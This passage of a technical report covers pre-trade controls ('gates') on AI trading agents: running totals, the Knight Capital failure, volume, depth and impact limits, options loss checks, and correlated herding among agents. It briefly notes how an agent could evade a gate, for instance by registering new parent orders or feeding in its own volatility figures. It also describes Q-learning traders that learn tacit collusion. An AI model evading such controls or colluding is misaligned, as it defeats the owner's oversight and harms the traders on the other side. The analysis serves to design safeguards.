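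shares bought by children + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child ≤ shares in the parent

Suppose the customer approves a purchase of 90 shares at $100, and the agent's program sends it in three orders of 30. A bug then stops the program from registering completed trades, so it keeps sending more. Each child order is worth $3,000 and passes every check on individual orders. If the account has bought nothing else that day, the $30,000 limit lets through ten of them, or 300 shares, while the running total would stop the fourth.

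This check works only if the gate can identify which orders belong together. With a conventional execution algorithm, the parent order is recorded before the first child order is sent. A language model may buy some shares, read more news and buy again without a parent order. The gate could require the agent to register the whole trade first and link each child order to it. But an agent could register a new parent order whenever it reached the limit on the last one, so the gate would still need a limit on the total for each stock, however the agent describes its orders.

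Splitting an order can also weaken a price collar. Suppose the collar is 2% and each child order pushes the price up by 1%. If the gate compares each child with the latest quote, all of them pass, and four orders raise the price from $100 to about $104. For large market orders, FINRA lists as an effective practice comparing later child orders with the quote or last sale at the time the first was sent. With the reference fixed at $100, the gate would reject the third child because the price would already be above $102.

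### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the most expensive failure of a running total recorded in an SEC case, which lasted about 45 minutes. Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. A Knight router called SMARS received parent orders from elsewhere in the firm and sent child orders to the market.

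SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares that the child orders had bought or sold and stopped the code once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code but did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

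From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it had no working count of completed trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

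While looking for the cause, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because the flag on incoming orders now started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident or deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

| | |
| --- | --- |
| Customer orders that triggered the fault | 212 |
| Trades | More than 4 million |
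| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Stocks affected | 154 |
| Unwanted long positions | About $3.5 billion in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted short positions | About $3.15 billion in 74 stocks |
| Knight's loss | More than $460 million |

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have been almost useless. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

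Knight had controls, but most were in systems that orders passed through before they reached SMARS. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. Counting both would have blocked the first unnecessary child order. SMARS had a price check that kept limit prices within 9.5% of the best quote. It didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

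Trades that SMARS couldn't match to an unfilled parent order went into the 33 Account, an internal account with a gross position limit of $2 million. Across the 154 stocks, the unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit almost immediately. But Knight had not linked the limit to order entry, and SMARS kept trading.

Instead, Knight relied on people watching a monitor called PMON, which showed positions after trades had happened. It didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account also held positions from other sources.

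Knight also had no overall capital limit that could stop orders automatically. Such a limit would have needed to count gross positions, because Knight's long and short positions largely offset each other. Its net position at the end was only about $350 million, compared with $6.65 billion gross.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block orders.

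Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival, helped rescue the firm and merged with it the following year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

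An agent's program could fail in the same way if it alone counts its trades. The gate should keep a separate count from the broker's reports of completed trades and use it to block orders.

### Totals across systems, venues and brokers

A gate can add up only the orders it receives, so three systems with separate daily limits of $30,000 allow a combined $90,000 a day.

The simplest solution is to divide the total among the venues. The SEC's 2010 release gives the example of a customer with a $1 million credit limit and access to five trading venues. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each venue, but it can't use the unused portion of one venue's limit to justify raising another's. The gates don't need to communicate, and the total can't exceed $1 million. However, the customer can't place a $300,000 order at one venue even with no other orders open.

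A shared ledger wastes less capacity because every gate reserves what it needs from the same running total before it passes an order, as the two copies of the program did in the example above. But the reservation adds a delay, and if the ledger goes down, every gate must stop or use a fallback. A sensible fallback would be a small fixed allowance for each gate, with all the allowances together totaling no more than the capacity left in the ledger.

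The ledger also has to be accurate. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own logs with the records of trading venues, brokers and clearing firms, and to do so in real time when those parties provide real-time data. Firms must also be able to calculate the current exposure of each trader and client.

Brokers have struggled with this for years. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) said that brokers using several stand-alone control systems must coordinate them. In 2017, FINRA's *Market Access Controls* described firms that did not adequately consider their total use of capital and credit. FINRA's more recent findings still include firms that rely too heavily on stand-alone systems and don't consider their controls together. In its example, a customer sends an excessive number of messages over several connections and venues, so no single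 system records too many.

Limiting the total is harder when a customer has agents at several brokers, because the brokers don't share data about the customer's accounts. Suppose the customer has agents at Robinhood, Coinbase and Kraken and wants to invest at most $30,000 a day in total. Setting a $10,000 daily limit at each would work if all three offered one. Software that reads all three accounts could calculate the total, but it could stop an order only if the agents sent their orders through it. Without either option, the customer can still cap the combined loss by limiting the money in each account and turning off borrowing.

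## Limits that change with market conditions

A $9,600 purchase is below the example account's $10,000 ceiling whichever share the agent buys. In a share that trades $40 million a day, it is 0.024% of a day's trading and will hardly affect the price. In a share that trades $60,000 a day, it is 16%, so the agent will probably push up the price it pays and may struggle to sell the shares later. A contextual limit allows for this difference because its value depends on current conditions, such as trading volume, volatility (how much the price moves) or the position the account already holds.

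A fixed order limit can far exceed a stock's normal trading volume. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Some of its trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which it cut to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating. Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. It paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

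### Volume and displayed depth

The simplest contextual limit caps each order at a percentage of the share's usual trading:

maximum order value = the lower of the fixed ceiling and (percentage × average daily value traded)

At 2%, the share that trades $60,000 a day gets a limit of $1,200. For the share that trades $40 million, 2% would be $800,000, so the $10,000 ceiling still applies.

Average volume typically covers the past few weeks, so it doesn't show whether there are enough buyers now. On 17 May 2013, a Merrill trader was selling Anadarko Petroleum shares through an order equal to about 12% of average daily volume. Shortly before the close, the trader worried that part of the order was stuck in the firm's system. According to Markets Media, the trader entered a new order to sell 150,000 shares with an aggressive algorithm, and the price fell from $90.24 to $0.01 in the last second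 of trading. The exchanges cancelled all trades at or below $87.56. The market could not absorb in seconds the 12% of a day's volume that it might have absorbed over several hours.

A limit based on displayed depth uses the order book itself. Depth is the number of shares on offer at or near the current price. For a purchase, the check is

quantity ≤ fraction × shares that others offer within a set distance of the midpoint

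For a sale, the gate counts the bids instead. It should leave out the account's own waiting orders, since the agent can't sensibly trade with itself. Displayed depth is a rough measure, because some traders hide part of their orders and others may cancel theirs before the agent's order arrives.

Depth also needs time to recover. An agent limited to half the displayed shares could buy half of them, then half of what was left, and soon have most of the book. Among the failings FINRA has found at brokers is setting price and size thresholds without considering historical and available liquidity, or how long liquidity takes to replenish. (Liquidity is the capacity of a market to absorb orders without much change in price.) One way to include replenishment is

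quantity + shares bought in the past *r* minutes ≤ fraction × usual depth

where *r* is the time the book normally takes to refill.

### Market-impact checks

A market-impact check estimates how far an order will move the price and rejects it if the answer is too large. Researchers often use a formula called the square-root law, which *The "double" square-root law* (2025) applies to data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange:

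impact = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Q is the size of the parent order, V is the day's volume, σ is the share's daily volatility, and Y is a constant near 1. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) reports that the law fits shares, futures and options in different regions and periods, and treats it as a good first approximation. Small orders have a disproportionately large impact because only a limited quantity is available to trade at any instant.

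A gate can turn the formula around to get a size limit:

maximum Q = V × (maximum impact ÷ (Y × σ))²

Because of the square, doubling the volatility cuts the permitted order to a quarter if volume stays the same.

The constant matters just as much, and it is hard to measure. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated it for Apple shares from public order and trade records, which don't identify who traded. Vasaikar grouped runs of trades in the same direction into 1,012 presumed parent orders and got a value of 0.69. But these runs can include other people's trades, which earlier research suggests roughly doubles the estimate, so Vasaikar also gives a corrected value of 0.34. The lower value would permit orders about four times as large, so the higher one is the more cautious choice for a gate.

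The law also has a limited range. *Co-impact* (2018) found that it works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Both of the $9,600 purchases above fall outside that range. This hardly matters for the purchase that is 0.024% of daily volume, since its impact is tiny. A simple volume cap is a better control for the purchase that is 16% of daily volume.

*Co-impact* also finds that when many traders act at once, the price responds to their combined volume. This could be a problem for agents that use the same model and read the same news. If 100 agents each buy 0.05% of a day's volume, together they buy 5%, and the formula gives a price move ten times as large as any one agent's gate would predict. A gate that checks only one account cannot correct for this.

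### A calm market and a turbulent one

A price collar can also follow the market. One simple version is

tolerance = ½ × daily volatility, but never below 0.5% or above 3%

with volatility estimated from recent prices. Take a share with a midpoint of $50 and an average volume of 16,000 shares a day, worth $800,000. The gate applies the account's $10,000 ceiling, a volume limit of 2%, a depth limit of half the shares on offer within 0.5% of the midpoint, and a maximum impact of 0.25% (with Y at 0.7). It uses average volume for V.

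| | Calm | Turbulent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily volatility | 2% | 5% |
| Shares on offer within 0.5% of the midpoint | 600 | 120 |
| Price collar | 1%, up to $50.50 | 2.5%, up to $51.25 |
| Limit from the $10,000 ceiling | 198 shares | 195 shares |
| Limit from volume | 320 shares | 320 shares |
| Limit from depth | 300 shares | 60 shares |
| Limit from impact | 510 shares | 81 shares |
| Largest purchase allowed | 198 shares | 60 shares |

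In the calm market, the fixed ceiling is the strictest limit, so the contextual limits have no effect. In the turbulent market, the depth limit cuts the largest purchase by more than two thirds. The volume limit stays at 320 shares because it is based on a long-run average.

When prices move quickly, the collar widens because a narrow one would reject many reasonable orders. The agent can then pay up to $1.25 a share above the midpoint instead of 50 cents, so the size limit shrinks to restrict the total. On 60 shares, the agent can pay at most $75 above the midpoint, compared with $99 on 198 shares in the calm market. If the gate widened the collar but left the size limit alone, the maximum would be about $244.

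### Price bands on exchanges

Exchanges have their own moving price limits. Under the LULD Plan, short for limit up-limit down, US exchanges prevent trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. Cboe's *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs* gives the formula:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

If a share's previous close was above $3, its price bands are set 5% above and below its average price if it is in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. An S&P 500 share with an average price of $50 can therefore trade between $47.50 and $52.50. If the best bid reaches the upper band, or the best offer reaches the lower one, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*.

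The reference price moves during the day, but the percentage doesn't widen when the share becomes more volatile. The bands stop sudden jumps, but a share can lose 20% in an afternoon without touching them if it falls slowly enough for the reference price to keep up. For the example account, a 2% collar will normally reject an order well before the exchange's band matters. A broker's collar adds little protection if it is wider than the band, and FINRA has found that some firms don't consider these bands when setting their limits.

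The bands used to be twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading, and during the last 25 minutes for some shares. The SEC ended the doubling in 2019, when it also made the plan permanent (Federal Register, 2019). All three public comments supported the change.

Price bands work differently overnight. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca scheduled their first overnight session, intended mostly for overseas investors, for 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets 20% bands that stay in place from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., when there are fewer orders and wider gaps between bids and offers. The listing exchange calculates the bands from the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of these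 two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one.

If a share closes at $50 and good results then lift it to $60 by 7:45 p.m., the bands are $40 and $72. A band based only on the close would have an upper limit of $60, where the share was already trading. For shares that closed at $1 or more, the bands must also be at least $3 from the reference price, so a $5 share can trade between $2 and $8. Trading does not pause automatically when the price reaches a band, but the listing exchange can halt the share for the rest of the night.

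An agent that trades at night therefore gets much less protection from the exchange. Its owner could keep the 2% collar, lower the size limits or block overnight orders. FINRA considers it effective practice for controls to cover all trading sessions.

### Time, events and the account's own condition

Trading volume varies even during a normal day. Vasaikar found that Apple's volume in the first and last 15 minutes was 5.8 times its midday level. A better volume limit would therefore be a percentage of the volume expected over the next 15 minutes. If 320 shares of a stock normally trade in 15 minutes at midday and 1,856 in the last 15 minutes of the day, a 10% limit allows an order of 32 shares at midday and 185 just before the close.

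Auctions need separate limits because they collect orders and match them at a single price, so the depth of the ordinary order book is a poor guide. In Citigroup's failed closing-auction trade of May 2018, the client's whole position was 1.5 times the share's average daily volume, according to the PRA. The 2 million shares that Citigroup bought with no price limit were therefore about 85% of a normal day's trading. The firm then required its traders to get a senior desk head's approval for orders with no price limit. A gate could require a limit price on every auction order and compare the quantity with the share's usual auction volume.

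Limits based on past volatility work poorly around company announcements. A share may barely move in the hours before quarterly results and then jump 15% when they come out, so the measured risk is low just before the jump. The gate can instead use a calendar, for example by requiring a person to approve any purchase in the hour before scheduled results. Overnight bands end at 4 a.m. partly because many companies publish news before the market opens, and the exchanges wanted prices to respond without bands based on the previous day.

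Corporate actions, such as share splits, can make correct historical data misleading. In a ten-for-one split, each $50 share becomes ten shares worth $5 each. A gate that still used the old closing price as its reference would reject every sensible order. A reverse split can make a volume limit too loose. If ten $50 shares become one worth $500, average volume falls from 16,000 shares to 1,600. With the old average, a 2% limit would still allow 320 shares, a fifth of the new daily volume. FINRA recommends adapting controls to corporate actions. For the new night sessions, exchanges halt a share on the evening before a split, merger or other listed action takes effect and resume trading at 8 a.m., according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026).

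Limits can also depend on the time left until an option expires, because the option's price can change much faster near expiry. In the last two days, a gate could allow only orders that close existing option positions.

A holding's size should affect the next order as well. One measure is how long the account would need to sell it:

days to sell = position ÷ (maximum percentage of volume × average daily volume)

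Selling the $9,600 holding in the share that trades $60,000 a day would take 1.6 trading days at 10% of daily volume. If the customer wants to be able to sell any position within a day, the gate must block purchases that would take this holding above $6,000, even if each order is small.

Recent losses can also lower the limits. For instance, the gate might halve the maximum purchase after the account loses 5% in a week. The losses could come from bad luck, faulty data or a change in the agent's model, and smaller orders give the customer time to find out which. The rule should apply only to purchases.

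### When the reference data is wrong

Each of these limits needs data that a fixed limit doesn't, so it can fail in more ways. In June 2024, the organisation that distributes prices for NYSE stocks had a fault in its price bands, possibly caused by new software. Fortune (2024) reports that after Berkshire Hathaway's shares appeared at a discount, the NYSE halted some stocks and then reviewed trades for cancellation. The distributor went back to the previous version of the software. A gate that compared orders only with the latest trade could have accepted an order at the discounted price as normal. A second data supplier might not help, because both may resell the same feed.

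A missing price is easy to detect unless the software replaces it with a number. At Citigroup in May 2022, the same outage put a false value on the trader's screen and caused the warning about the basket's total to fail. Anyone choosing a set of controls should therefore check which of them rely on the same feed.

A fallback price keeps the gate working when the usual price is unavailable, but it is less reliable. The gate might use the midpoint if it is less than five seconds old, and otherwise the last trade price from the past minute, with the size limit cut in half. The lower limit keeps the account from trading at full size on a less reliable price. If neither price is available, the gate would reject buy orders and refer sell orders to a person.

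The data must also come from a feed that the agent can't write to. If the agent reported volatility itself, it could widen its collar by getting a number wrong or copying one from an unreliable website. The same applies to the calendar of announcements and the record of recent losses. The agent can still influence an independent feed, because its trades become part of the market data. In a rarely traded share, the most recent trade may be the agent's own purchase, so a collar based on that price would move up with each purchase. A midpoint calculated from other traders' quotes is harder for the agent to shift.

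### The dispute over moving limits

The best argument for contextual limits is that people adjust fixed limits anyway, and often badly. Citigroup's staff, for example, raised a threshold in March 2020 and then left it there. A formula based on volatility would have raised the threshold and later lowered it automatically. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure the market impact of their orders during the session and update their controls as conditions change.

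But if the limit changes every minute, nobody can retest after every change, as ESMA advises, and risk and compliance staff can't review each one. The briefing doesn't explain how to combine these recommendations. A reasonable approach is for those staff to approve the formula and the highest and lowest values it can produce, and to test it with data from calm days, crashes and feed failures. A fixed hard block can sit above the moving limit in case the formula goes wrong.

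Moving limits are also harder to explain. A customer may see the gate accept an order at 10:00 and reject an identical one at 10:05. To answer a complaint or investigate a loss, the broker needs a record of the quote, depth and volatility behind each decision, whereas with a fixed limit it needs only the order and the limit.

A more serious objection is that a limit may tighten when selling is most urgent. Suppose the agent holds 190 shares in the turbulent market above, and the gate lets it sell 60 every five minutes. If the price falls by $1 between orders, the agent gets $50, $49 and $48 a share for the first three orders and $47 for the last ten shares, or $9,290 in total. Selling everything at once would also have pushed the price down, but at an average of $49.50 a share it would have raised $9,405. If the price had recovered, the slower sale would have been better. Since the price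 movement can't be known in advance, it is sensible to give sales of existing holdings a looser limit than purchases and still require a minimum price.

A collar that widens with volatility has the opposite problem, since it loosens when mistakes are most expensive. An agent's own orders can also widen it. Buying a thinly traded share pushes up the price, which raises the measured volatility and allows the agent's next order at an even higher price. A cap on the collar, like the 3% maximum in the example, limits the damage.

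Studies of exchanges' price limits have found mixed effects. *Price Bands and Their Effects on Equity Markets*, by Gatchev, Seth and colleagues, found that bands on newly listed Indian shares made prices less variable, but that individual investors sold more and trades moved prices more. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes earlier studies in which prices accelerated as they approached a daily limit, perhaps because traders hurried to act before it stopped them. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* found no such effect and concluded that limits can calm temporary volatility and help markets recover after a crash.

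These studies concern public limits that apply to everyone. Other traders can't see the limit on one customer's agent, so they have no reason to rush their trades because of it. But the agent might rush its own trades if the gate reported that the agent's allowance was about to shrink.

The example account can get most of the benefit without a moving limit. If the approved list contains only shares that trade at least $10 million a day on average, a $10,000 order is never more than 0.1% of average daily volume. Limits based on depth and volatility are worth the extra complexity when the agent is allowed to buy small-company shares, new crypto coins or options, or to trade at night.

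## Risks that order size does not measure

The limits described so far restrict how much an order buys or sells. For shares bought with the account's own cash, they also restrict the loss, because a $10,000 purchase cannot lose more than $10,000. This is no longer true if an agent can trade options or borrow money. Size limits also do not address the risk that an account's holdings all fall together, or that thousands of accounts make the same trade.

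### Two orders for one contract

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, until an expiry date. The seller collects a payment, the premium, and must buy the share at the strike if the buyer uses that right. One US contract covers 100 shares. At expiry, a put with a $100 strike is worth $20 a share if the share trades at $80, and nothing if it trades at $104.

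Wang and Saxena's *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* compares two positions. In one, the agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys a put with a $95 strike, and the two trades together bring in $1 a share. Traders call this combination a spread. If the share falls below $95, the agent loses the $5 between the strikes but keeps the $1:

(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400 per contract

In the other position, the agent has only the sold put. If the share falls to zero, the loss is

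(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900 per contract

(The sold put alone would bring in slightly more than $1, so the true maximum is a little lower.)

A cap on quantity treats these orders alike because each is for one contract, and so does a cap on premium because each brings in roughly $100. Valuing the options by their strikes is even worse. A gate that did this would value the sold put at $10,000 and the spread at $19,500, because it would count the spread's second put as extra exposure. With a $10,000 ceiling, it would reject the spread, which is the safer order, and send the sold put to the customer for approval.

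Twenty of the sold puts could lose $198,000, almost twice what the example account holds, compared with $8,000 for twenty of the spreads. A call gives its buyer the right to buy a share at the strike. Because the share price has no ceiling, selling a call has no maximum loss unless the seller owns the share or another call. In 2018, after the gas price jumped 18%, a fund that had sold uncovered options on natural gas told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more, according to Wang and Saxena.

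### Checking the maximum loss

A maximum-loss check calculates the worst result at expiry and compares it with a limit:

maximum loss = largest value, over all share prices, of (payouts owed − payouts received − net premium collected)

For options with the same expiry date, the gate can find the maximum loss by testing a price of zero and each strike, then checking whether the loss keeps growing above the highest strike. These tests are enough because the result changes direction only at a strike. The spread loses $4 a share at zero and at $95, and gains $1 a share at $100, so its maximum loss is $400 per contract. If a position includes more sold calls than its bought calls and shares can cover, the loss has no limit and the gate should reject the order.

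Wang and Saxena recommend checking the whole order and each of its parts, because the parts may not trade together. If only the sale goes through, the account has the $9,900 risk. But a gate that applied a $400 limit to each part alone would reject every spread of this kind. One solution, used by the alpaca-options-agent project, is to send the spread as a single order that the exchange fills in full or not at all. The gate can then apply the limit to the whole spread and reject a sold put that arrives alone.

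The agent could also sell the bought put later to collect some cash. That order closes a position and reduces the number of contracts in the account, so a rule that always allows closing orders would pass it, but the maximum loss would rise from $400 to nearly $9,900. The gate should therefore calculate the maximum loss of everything the account would hold after each order, including closing orders. Only 4 of the 22 order-placing systems in the survey calculate and enforce a maximum loss before a trade.

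The maximum possible loss on an order does not measure how likely a loss is. An agent that buys an option can lose only the premium, but it can lose money even when it correctly predicts the direction of the share price. In one example from Wang and Saxena, an agent buys a 30-day call before a company announcement, when the option's price reflects an expected volatility of 80% a year. If expected volatility falls to 25% after the news, the agent loses money unless the share has risen more than 8.7%.

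### Delta, margin and stress loss

An option's delta is the change in its price when the share price moves by $1. It can be used to convert an option into the holding of shares that would gain or lose the same amount on a small move:

delta-adjusted exposure = contracts × multiplier × delta × share price

Suppose the share in the example trades at $104, its volatility is 25% a year and the options expire in 30 days. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, then gives a premium of about $1 for the spread and these results for one contract:

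| | Spread | Sold put alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delta-adjusted exposure at $104 | $1,900 | $2,900 |
| Delta-adjusted exposure at $90 | $1,400 | $8,300 |
| Loss if the share falls 20% at once | $390 | $1,550 |
| Loss if the share falls 50% at once | $400 | $4,670 |
| Maximum loss | $400 | $9,900 |

Measured by delta at $104, the sold put is about one and a half times as risky as the spread, but it can lose about 25 times as much. Delta describes only the effect of small price moves, and it changes as the price does. The gate measures an exposure of $8,300 only after the loss has happened.

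Margin is the money that a broker requires in an account as security for loans and for options sold. A gate can reject orders that would make this figure negative:

spare margin = account value after loans − sum of (margin rate × value of each position)

Suppose the customer adds a $100,000 loan to the original $100,000, the most that Regulation T, the US rule on borrowing to buy shares, allows, and the agent buys $200,000 of shares. If the shares fall 20%, they are worth $160,000 and the customer has $60,000 after the loan, a 40% loss. At a margin rate of 25%, the account needs $40,000 and has $20,000 to spare. The broker may then raise the rate to 40% because the market is turbulent, an increase that the margin check on the original purchase could not take into account. The account would then need $64,000 and be $4,000 short, and the broker could start selling the shares.

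A stress test revalues the account under a set of imagined events:

stress loss = largest loss in any of the chosen scenarios

This measure works for options and borrowed money, and it can combine a fall in prices with a rise in volatility. But its result depends on the scenarios chosen. With a $2,000 limit, a test that stopped at a 20% fall would pass the sold put, while one that included a 50% fall would reject it. A single company's shares sometimes lose half their value overnight, for example after a failed drug trial.

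### Holdings that fall together

Suppose the account has five positions of $10,000, and each has a daily volatility of 2%, or $200. How much the whole portfolio moves depends on the correlation between the positions, which is 0 if their moves are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If every pair has the same correlation,

combined standard deviation = $200 × √(5 + 5 × 4 × correlation)

If an agent holds five $10,000 stock positions, each with a daily standard deviation of 2%, the portfolio's daily standard deviation is about $447 if the positions are independent and $917 if the correlation between them is 0.8. A single $50,000 position with the same volatility would have a standard deviation of $1,000, so at that correlation the five holdings provide hardly any diversification. Gross exposure is $50,000 in every case, and a cap on each stock would not distinguish the two five-stock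 portfolios. An agent told to buy little-known AI suppliers is likely to build the more correlated one.

A value-at-risk (VaR) limit takes correlation into account. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 20. If daily returns follow a normal distribution,

95% one-day VaR = 1.645 × combined standard deviation

The independent portfolio has a VaR of $736 and the correlated one has a VaR of $1,508, so a $1,000 VaR limit would allow only the independent one.

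The volatility and correlation used to calculate VaR usually come from past prices. If the last year was calm and showed a correlation of 0.2, VaR would be $987 and the portfolio would pass. In a crash, volatility might double and the correlation rise to 0.8, raising VaR to about $3,000. The gate would calculate this higher figure only after the agent had bought everything.

VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses are on the worst days. The sold put has a VaR of about $90 because on 19 days out of 20 the share doesn't fall far enough to cause a large loss. VaR limits can also make a crash worse. When volatility jumps, VaR rises at every fund that uses it, and funds that sell to get back under their limits push prices down further.

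### When many agents choose the same trade

The arithmetic for five holdings also applies to many agents. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's trading into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and everything else. If the "everything else" has variance σ² for each of N agents and an average correlation of ρ between them, then

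variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding agents reduces the first term but not ρσ², so errors that the agents share don't cancel out, however many agents there are.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and estimated that even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of a single model's variance. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding that ten forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

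Trading agents can buy the same stock at the same time even when they don't communicate. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 agents each traded a $100,000 paper account at live prices for seven days in October. The agents used four model families and worked in groups of ten. In some groups the agents were isolated, while in others they could read each other's posts or notes. All 50 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSM, 46 of them on the first day. Five that had no contact with any other agent bought at the same price in the same second.

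Communication increased the overlap for two of the four families. Excluding an index fund, pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had on average 14% of their money in the same holdings, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups that could communicate. The clearest difference was in selling. In isolated groups, 14% to 53% of sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock. In communicating groups, 40% to 91% did, and most of these were the agents' decisions rather than automatic stop orders.

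Fayaz and colleagues tested only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so some of these differences could be chance. Paper trades also can't move prices, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage simultaneous selling would do. It does show why limits on each account don't protect against simultaneous trades, since fifty purchases of $9,000 would all be below the example account's ceiling.

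A mix of models may not solve the problem either. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. Adding explanatory text to a layoff announcement raised the Mistral agents' share of the resulting orders from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across 30 pairs of runs, the total went from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases. Rewording an announcement about raising money also changed which families traded, but their responses offset each other, so the balance of buying and selling changed little. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so current ones may be less sensitive to wording.

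Similar trading isn't always harmful. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market, the models' shared judgment was correct, and the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so part of the effect may have come from following instructions. Each simulation used one model family and one asset, and real markets have more variety.

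Evidence on whether trading agents herd is mixed. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) followed crypto accounts in which agents traded real money for 21 days, and counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes. But 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the coin being traded, even though all the agents used the same model. An experiment by Hansen and Lee, cited by Li and Bandyopadhyay, found that language models herded less than finance professionals had in the original version of the experiment.

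Platforms can unintentionally steer agents towards the same trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) found that agents chose entries just inside the top three of a leaderboard 1.75 times as often as those just below. A broker's list of popular shares could have a similar effect.

For now, agents' accounts are too small to move large stocks. Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agent accounts hold about $1,700 each on average. If a tenth of them put a tenth of their money into one company, they would buy about $2.5 million of its shares. That is 6% of a day's trading in a stock with a daily volume of $40 million, but about 40 times the daily volume of a stock that trades $60,000 a day.

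### Learning algorithms that collude

Some agents may harm a market by trading too little. A trader who knows that an asset is underpriced can profit by buying it, but the purchases push up the price. If two such traders compete, they buy more and earn less in total than if both held back. The extra profit from holding back comes at the expense of the people they trade with.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could learn this without being able to communicate. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Two of them traded repeatedly in a simulated market alongside random traders, other investors and a market maker who set the price. Each program had the asset's current value, plus its value and price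 in the previous period. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions and measured

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

When there was little random trading, the index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. In the next period both programs traded aggressively and lost profit, so the first program was punished for deviating. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the index fell to zero.

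When there was a lot of random trading, the programs also earned more than competitive profits, but neither reacted when the other traded more aggressively. Aggressive trades produced larger swings in profit, and after a few unlucky losses the programs stopped trying them and never learned that they were worthwhile. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. People on the other side of the trades lose money either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If programs punish each other, a regulator might restrict the data they use to detect a rival's move. If they have learned badly, better training would make them compete.

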